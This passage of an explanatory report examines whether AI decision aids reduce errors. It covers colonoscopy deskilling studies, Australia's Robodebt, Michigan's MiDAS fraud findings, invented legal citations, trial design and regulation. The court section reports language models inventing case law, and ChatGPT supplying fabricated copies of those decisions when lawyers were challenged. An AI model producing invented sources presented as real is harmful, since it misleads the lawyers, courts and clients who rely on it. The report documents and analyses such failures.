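In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

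| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a decline as large as the Polish one (0.69) is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The study could also have missed a decline in finding polyps under 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning may have hidden any loss of skill, since the first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart on average.

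Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect might fade once the software is gone. But doctors at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms alternated between working with and without it for three years, and their detection without AI held steady. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 4,712 examinations there, also found that the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one hospital, however, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

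AI might also change which growths doctors miss, much as Hawk-Eye changed which balls umpires misjudged. The Japanese doctors found 16 cancers with AI and 31 without it, in patient groups of equal size. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out this difference and suggests that the AI's marks drew the doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. Distracting marks are unlikely to make doctors overlook many tumours of that size, so a difference between the patients seems the better explanation. But the study can't rule out distraction, because it did not assign patients at random.

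### Lost skill or less effort

Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, suggests that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more of their attention into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. That could be sensible while the software is on, but it becomes dangerous if doctors keep doing it when the software is off. The letter recommends regular practice without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

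Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, from June 2026, presents the Polish study as showing how quickly AI can erode people's abilities. It doesn't mention the Norwegian trial, published two weeks earlier. The article's better evidence of forgetting comes from a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

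The article also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The engineers who used the assistant had learned less from the task, rather than losing a skill they already had. A before-and-after study of experienced staff will miss this effect in newcomers who have always worked with such a tool, because they have no earlier unaided performance to compare with.

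Three months is also too short to detect slow changes. The umpires' shift took more than a year to develop, and technology-related prescribing errors at the Sydney children's hospital may have started to rise again after the first year.

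## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

An official inquiry can uncover mistakes that no researcher thought to count. Researchers who compare decisions before and after a system is introduced have to choose what to measure, whereas an inquiry starts from complaints and can make an organisation hand over its documents and explain itself.

Two well-documented failures occurred at welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan. Both agencies largely removed human judgement. Their software raised debts or found fraud, usually before anyone had looked at the case, although thousands of the Michigan cases did go to an investigator. These failures are relevant to decision support only in the extreme case where a person approves whatever the software proposes. A third, current example is invented citations in court filings, where lawyers still decide what to file.

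### How Robodebt created debts

In Australia, a person's income support for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on employers' totals of earnings over much longer periods. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported on it in July 2023.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains the method. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

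Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, that a recipient can earn $100 without losing any of it, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full benefit for the other 13. The department has paid her exactly what it owed. But her employer reports $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 over 26 fortnights.

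| The 13 fortnights without work | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $4,550 |

With the 10% penalty the scheme could add, she now owes $5,005. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

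Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a man on benefit all year earned $200 in every second fortnight and declared none of it, the department overpaid him by $650. His average is $100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the department calculates that he owes nothing.

### What caseworkers had done before

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of figures was only a reason to look at the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, they obtained detailed pay records from the employer. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income.

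Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect to average the incomes of most of the rest.

The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed for those years. Officers had already selected the files most likely to show overpayments, so genuine overpayments were probably rarer among the rest. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

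The government eventually repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. It refunded every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, so it probably refunded some people it really had overpaid. To identify them, it would have needed the pay records it had failed to collect.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. One cause of false findings closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including those he claimed for.

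WKAR (2017) reported that people found guilty of fraud faced penalties, wage deductions and the loss of tax refunds. A claimant named Patterson paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, according to Michigan Public (2015), and a judge found no evidence of fraud.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

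| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal overturned the finding of fraud. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

The investigators' cases are the closest thing here to decision support, and their findings were wrong about half as often as the computer's. But the table doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because it covers only cases that ended in a penalty. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases, of which 85 were wrong, as in the first row. If they upheld all 15 correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, and they would have caught about six of every seven mistakes. But 44% of their findings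 would also be wrong if the computer sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong, and they approved every one.

Investigators also made one of the computer's mistakes, which was to rely on averaged wages. Halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of them. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. Excluding those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. An investigator who follows the agency's own method is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. Some of these claimants may still have worked while claiming, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't.

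Other figures for MiDAS are higher because they cover different cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings were wrong, but a news report in the AI Incident Database explains that this figure came from a first batch of 22,427 computer-made findings. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gave an error rate of 92% because judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals. People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so that rate is weak evidence about everyone else. The 70% figure is a better guide to the findings as a whole, although it omits the 4,955 cases that went to appeal.

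### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who draft a filing with a language model can check every case it cites before they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent failure, two lawyers in New York submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and their opponents challenged the decisions, the lawyers supplied what they said were copies, which also came from ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such material, reports that the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. These were commission errors, because a search of any legal database would have shown that the decisions did not exist.

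More experienced users have made the same mistake. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case. According to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database of such hallucinations held 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026. Most do not involve professionals. In June, people representing themselves accounted for about 60% of Charlotin's American cases and lawyers for 40%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes only 18% of its entries to lawyers or their firms, though it includes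 suspected and disputed cases.

The database's total can't show whether court filings contain more errors than before. Charlotin deliberately leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI, and the database doesn't record errors that AI prevents. For example, 40 of 1,000 filings written without AI might cite the wrong case or page. Of 1,000 similar filings written with AI, 15 might contain mistakes of that kind and another ten might cite invented cases. The number of faulty filings would fall from 40 to 25, but the database would gain ten entries. It would gain the same ten if 40 of the filings written with AI still cited the wrong case or page.

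Nobody has a reliable count of citation errors from before language models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, write that invented citations existed then but were rare, and mention one from 2009. When they tested an AI citation checker on excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, it found more than ten typing errors that people had made in citations. These errors are less serious than invented cases, but they had gone unnoticed for years. A commentator in Above the Law argues that courts seldom punished misquotation before ChatGPT, so part of the rise in recorded cases may come from closer scrutiny.

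The number of filings written with AI is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector classified from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. If the true share quadrupled while recorded cases doubled, the risk per AI-assisted filing would have halved.

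Even the trend is uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes most of the decline to better AI models. The decline may well be real, but late additions will shrink it. Subtracting the 2026 cases from his total leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted only 712 in the database two days before the end of 2025. He seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then.

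The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites an American appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge can detect an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real case to see that a lawyer has misdescribed it. Liu and colleagues had concluded in June that the problem was not correcting itself. Part of their evidence was a graph of the cumulative number of faulty filings, which can't fall even if new ones become rarer.

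Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". That is plausible, since American courts review millions of default judgments alone each year. But his database contains only mistakes that somebody caught and a court wrote about, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

### One mistake in every similar case

Adensamer and Klausner distinguished "retail bias" from "wholesale bias" in earlier work on policing and justice. Adensamer and colleagues define retail bias as bias from individual officials' decisions, which is limited in scope, time or place, and wholesale bias as bias from putting large groups of people through the same automated process.

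The distinction between retail and wholesale errors also applies to errors unrelated to prejudice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the court from ruling for the creditor, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting first. These are retail errors, which overworked staff miss in one file and catch in the next. Robodebt's averaging was a wholesale error, because it gave a wrong answer for the same kind of person every time. Someone with irregular earnings would have faced the same calculation for every year Robodebt covered, whereas a claimant with a careless caseworker may get a better one the next year.

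A trial can also easily miss wholesale errors. Suppose 100 agencies each decide 10,000 claims a year and officials get 1% of them wrong, making 10,000 mistakes in total. After the agencies introduce software, 99 of them make no mistakes, but a faulty rule at the remaining agency makes all 10,000 of its decisions wrong, so the total is unchanged. A trial at ten agencies chosen at random would have a 90% chance of missing the faulty one, in which case the software would appear to have eliminated error.

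Wholesale errors can also occur without software. Michigan's investigators made one by following an agency practice, and a mistake in a printed manual could have the same effect. Invented citations fall between wholesale and individual errors. They have a common cause, so a better model can reduce them everywhere at once, but they differ from filing to filing, so somebody has to look up each one.

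A repeated mistake can be easier to find and correct than scattered ones. In Los Angeles, somebody had to examine cases one at a time to find the faulty judgments. Robodebt produced so many similar complaints that newspapers were reporting them widely within about four months of the full launch. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel the debts as a group, without working out what each person had earned. Michigan reviewed more than 62,000 findings, began refunding $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

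But an organisation has to be willing to look for its errors. In 2014, in-house lawyers at a separate department, Social Services, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, but the debts continued until November 2019. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the Department of Human Services corrected that person's case and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound, and people went on paying for almost three more years for a mistake that was simple to identify and eventually simple to undo.

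### What inquiries can establish

An inquiry can establish that a kind of error exists, how it arose and how far it spread. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. This evidence let it trace Robodebt back to a budget proposal that didn't mention averaging and falsely said that how income was assessed would not change. A trial of the software would at most have shown that many of the debts were wrong.

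Inquiries are much weaker evidence about error rates and the net change in errors. To calculate the net change for Robodebt, the commission would have needed to know how often the earlier reviews were wrong and how many genuine overpayments officers had missed in files they never opened. Its overview gives neither figure. Michigan's review is more informative because it has a denominator, but it covers only people the agency had penalised. It can't show how many fraudulent claims the agency missed with MiDAS, or how many false accusations staff had made before MiDAS.

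Governments also choose to investigate systems that failed. They would not set up a royal commission into software that prevented a thousand wrong debts a year, so even a collection of thorough inquiries can't show what share of such systems fail.

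## What a study would have to measure to settle the question

The best studies so far each answer part of the question. The Kenyan trial followed patients, but for only 14 days. Westbrook's team in Sydney traced errors to the software, but had no comparison group after the first weeks. To find out whether a system reduces errors overall, researchers would have to follow patients, trace errors to the software and keep a comparison group in a single study that runs for years.

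### The comparison group and the ground truth

Researchers would start by choosing at random which clinicians or caseworkers get the system, while the others keep working without it. Errors can fall for unrelated reasons, as they did on the Sydney wards that kept using paper, and in a before-and-after study that fall would look like an effect of the software.

Keeping the comparison group unaided is difficult. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had to exclude 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups, and a faulty setting briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual officers would prevent most of this mixing. But Penda had only 16 clinics, so one unusually good clinic could skew the result.

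The people who decide whether a case contains an error shouldn't know which group it came from, because someone who expects the software to help may judge its users more kindly. The Kenyan trial is a good model. Two family doctors independently reviewed each possible treatment failure from a standard summary that didn't reveal the officer's group, and a third decided when they disagreed. The staff who phoned patients on days 3 and 14 didn't know the group either. Summaries are safer than the original notes because Penda's officers wrote longer notes when they had the tool, so a reader might guess from the length who had used it.

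After some decisions, even impartial reviewers cannot tell what the right answer was. Researchers then need a record that exists regardless of the decision, such as the hospital records in the Colorado child-protection trial. No such record exists for people a judge detains instead of releasing on bail, so a study of bail can estimate only the net change in errors.

### Counting errors by origin and severity

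Comparing the two groups' total errors also gives only the net change. To estimate how many errors the software removes and how many it adds, researchers can run it on the comparison group's cases and record its advice without showing it. They can then divide the cases in both groups by whether the advice was right.

Suppose an unaided group and an aided group each handle 10,000 cases, and the advice is right in 9,000 of them. In those 9,000, the unaided group makes 900 errors and the aided group makes 450. In the other 1,000, where the advice is wrong, the unaided group makes 100 errors and the aided group makes 250. The software has removed 450 errors and added 150, a net reduction of 300.

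As in the flight experiment, these figures are minimums, so reviewers should also trace individual errors to the software, as the Sydney pharmacists did.

Running a tool silently works best when its advice depends only on information that exists before the person acts, such as a scan. Penda's tool commented on what officers had typed. Officers who see its comments will type different things, so the cases where it gives wrong advice would not be comparable between the groups.

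Researchers should decide how to weight errors by severity before they see any results. In the flight experiment, whether the aid did more good than harm depended on the weights, so anyone who chose them afterward could choose the conclusion. People will still disagree about the weights, so researchers should also publish the unweighted counts and show at what weight the conclusion changes.

### Follow-up, updates and unaided skill

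A study at the Sydney children's hospital that ended after ten weeks would have measured mostly the difficulty of learning a new system. Other effects, such as a loss of skill, may take years to appear.

The software will change too over several years. Agweyu and colleagues tested one release of GPT-4o and describe their result as a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A longer study should record which version produced each piece of advice and keep the comparison group throughout, so researchers can compare each version with unaided work from the same months.

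Everyone in both groups should also be tested without the software before the study begins, and again perhaps every six months. If scores fall only among people who use the software, it is probably weakening their skill, and they will make more mistakes when it breaks down. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested such a decline but couldn't separate it from changes in patients and workload. Testing new recruits in both groups would show whether people who start out with the software ever learn to work without it.

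The seller shouldn't run the study, choose the reviewers or control publication. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study, but the Gates Foundation paid for the later trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for the later trial but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. However, two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, so the trial was more independent of OpenAI, which made the model, than of Penda, which used it.

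### How many patients

In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. The researchers' adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A new trial should therefore be able to detect a fall of about that size, for example from 2.0% to 1.6%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

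Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.0353, and the squared difference is 0.000016, so each group needs about 17,300 patients.

The formula treats every patient as independent, but patients who share a clinician are not. If one officer is careless, all of her patients are at greater risk, so 90 of her patients give less information than 90 patients of 90 different officers. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the answer by

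1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ, the intra-clinician correlation, measures how alike one clinician's patients are in their outcomes. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89. The trial now needs about 32,800 patients and 364 clinicians in each group.

| Change to detect | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, 90 per clinician |
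|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 32,800 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 138,200 |
| Hospital admission or death, down a fifth from 0.37% | 96,400 | 182,100 |

The Kenyan trial analysed about 4,700 patients per group. That was enough to detect the halving of treatment failures that the researchers had planned for, but it gave only about one chance in five of detecting a fall to 1.6%. The last row starts from the rate of hospital admissions and deaths among patients of the trial's unaided officers. Agweyu and colleagues considered enlarging the trial to study such events, but decided against it after outside statisticians estimated it would take more than 100,000 patients.

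Enrolling more patients with the same officers would not have been enough. As the number of patients per clinician grows, the information from each clinician approaches that of 1/ρ independent patients, or 100 when the correlation ρ is 0.01. The 52 officers with the tool could never have supplied more information than 5,200 independent patients. The researchers had assumed a smaller correlation, about 0.006, which would raise the limit only to about 9,300. At a correlation of 0.01, a trial needs at least 174 clinicians per group to detect a fall to 1.6%, and many more if each sees a realistic number of patients.

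Errors are so common that a study needs far fewer cases to detect a change in them than a change in outcomes. By the same formula, detecting the difference in treatment errors from the first Penda study (57% of visits against 49%) takes about 600 visits per group, before any correction. A sensible trial would therefore have reviewers look for errors in a random sample of cases and use routine records to follow everyone's health.

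### When randomisation seems impractical

Some people object that nobody can run such a trial once a tool is in use everywhere, or when its maker changes it every month. This objection is partly right. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling the 65,600 patients needed for both groups would take about 19 months, and a tool updated monthly would go through about 19 versions in that time.

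If a tool is updated often during a trial, the trial measures the effect of keeping the tool and accepting its updates. A hospital deciding whether to subscribe needs to know that effect. The average could hide one bad version, though, so researchers would also have to check the errors of each version separately.

A hospital that hasn't finished installing a system can use a stepped-wedge trial, as the Sydney children's hospital did, and introduce the system to its wards in random order. Managers may find this easier to accept than withholding the system from half the wards. But the comparison ends when the last ward switches, and in Sydney that took only weeks. Spacing the steps months apart would make the comparison longer, if managers kept to the schedule. Westbrook's team had planned to include a second hospital, but that hospital changed its plans for introducing the system and couldn't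 take part. Patients on the first wards also still face the risk of being treated while the staff are learning the system.

Where everyone already has the tool, the organisation can withhold the tool's advice in a random share of cases. Each clinician then works both with and without advice, so differences between clinicians largely cancel out. If the organisation withheld advice in 5% of cases, it would need about 200,000 cases to detect a fall in the error rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, a total that a national health service could reach quickly. Only 10,000 of those cases would go without advice, compared with 17,300 in an evenly divided trial.

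If clinicians have lost skill while using the tool, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study, this method will make the tool appear more useful than it has been. The result is still the right one for deciding whether to switch the tool off now. Staff have to know when the advice is off, or they may take a blank screen to mean that nothing is wrong.

Withholding advice is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Once good evidence shows that it does, patients treated without the advice bear a risk for the sake of the study, and someone independent should be able to stop the study. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend ending the trial.

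Running the system silently, without showing users its advice, avoids exposing anyone to bad advice. Researchers can still count how often the advice would have been wrong and how many human errors good advice might have prevented. They can't tell whether people would have followed the advice, so they can measure only the potential benefit. This method is especially useful for testing updates. If a new version runs silently beside the old one on 10,000 cases and gives different advice in 200, reviewers can concentrate on those 200.

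Running the software silently, without showing doctors its output, raises an ethical problem because it may detect a danger that the doctor has missed. Researchers who look at the output only months later can't help the patient, while researchers who watch it live will feel obliged to intervene, which spoils the comparison. They could agree beforehand to tell the doctor about threats to life and count those cases separately.

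Researchers can also plant cases with known answers in people's ordinary work. For example, they could give a radiologist an old mammogram from a woman who turned out to have cancer, with advice that wrongly clears it. About 400 planted cases would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often radiologists follow wrong advice. If the real software were wrong once in 1,000 cases, collecting 400 of its real errors would take 400,000 cases.

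Planted cases don't show how often the real advice is wrong, so they can't give the net change by themselves. They also have to be rare, because people check more when they meet more failures. Staff should agree to the practice in general, without knowing which cases are planted, and should know that managers won't use the results to punish them. Reading planted cases takes time away from real patients. A planted prescription is dangerous if it reaches the pharmacy, so this method suits scans and paper files better than live orders.

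### What guidelines and regulators require

The main reporting guidelines, the European Union's AI Act and American medical-device law contain no general rule requiring organisations to compare decisions made with and without a system once it is in use.

CONSORT-AI, the 2020 guideline that Agweyu and colleagues followed, covers the reporting of randomised trials of AI. Researchers following it should name the software version, explain how the software's output contributed to decisions, and report any analysis of its errors or justify not doing one. A randomised trial always has a comparison group, but that group may use another program rather than work unaided. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in real clinics, whatever their design, so a study can follow it in full without an unaided group.

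Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and courts, as well as some medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider could meet a threshold for the software's accuracy without finding out whether the people using it make fewer mistakes.

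The AI Act requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The results of the flight experiment suggest that awareness alone is a weak remedy.

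The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life after sale and check that it still complies with the Act. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for a study that lasts years. These duties may reveal errors the system adds, but an organisation can fulfil them without learning how many errors the system removes.

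Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 is outside the postponed sections, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists it as applying to products such as medical devices since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor, don't apply until later, so the duty probably has little effect before then. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could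 use the template to recommend a comparison with unaided work.

In the United States, the duties depend on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the software as a medical device. According to Cooley, software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the decision-support exemption, but software that suggests treatments from a patient's notes sometimes can. Exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

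Makers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. Like the database of invented citations, these reports don't record the errors that the software prevented. For programs that mark suspicious areas on scans, FDA guidance recommends comparing readers' performance with and without the program before sale. However, this comparison takes place under test conditions and doesn't continue once hospitals are using the program.

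Updates can also reach hospitals without a new review. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that if changes to an approved device follow the plan and the device remains safe and effective, they need no further application. The plan includes performance requirements, but the FDA's advice on what to put in it, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

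The FDA has asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in everyday clinical use, including what part human experts should play in reviewing it, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA still plans to finalise guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to one of its agendas.

Kenya's medical-device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial there went ahead because researchers and funders wanted the answer, and Penda was willing to switch the tool off for half of its officers.
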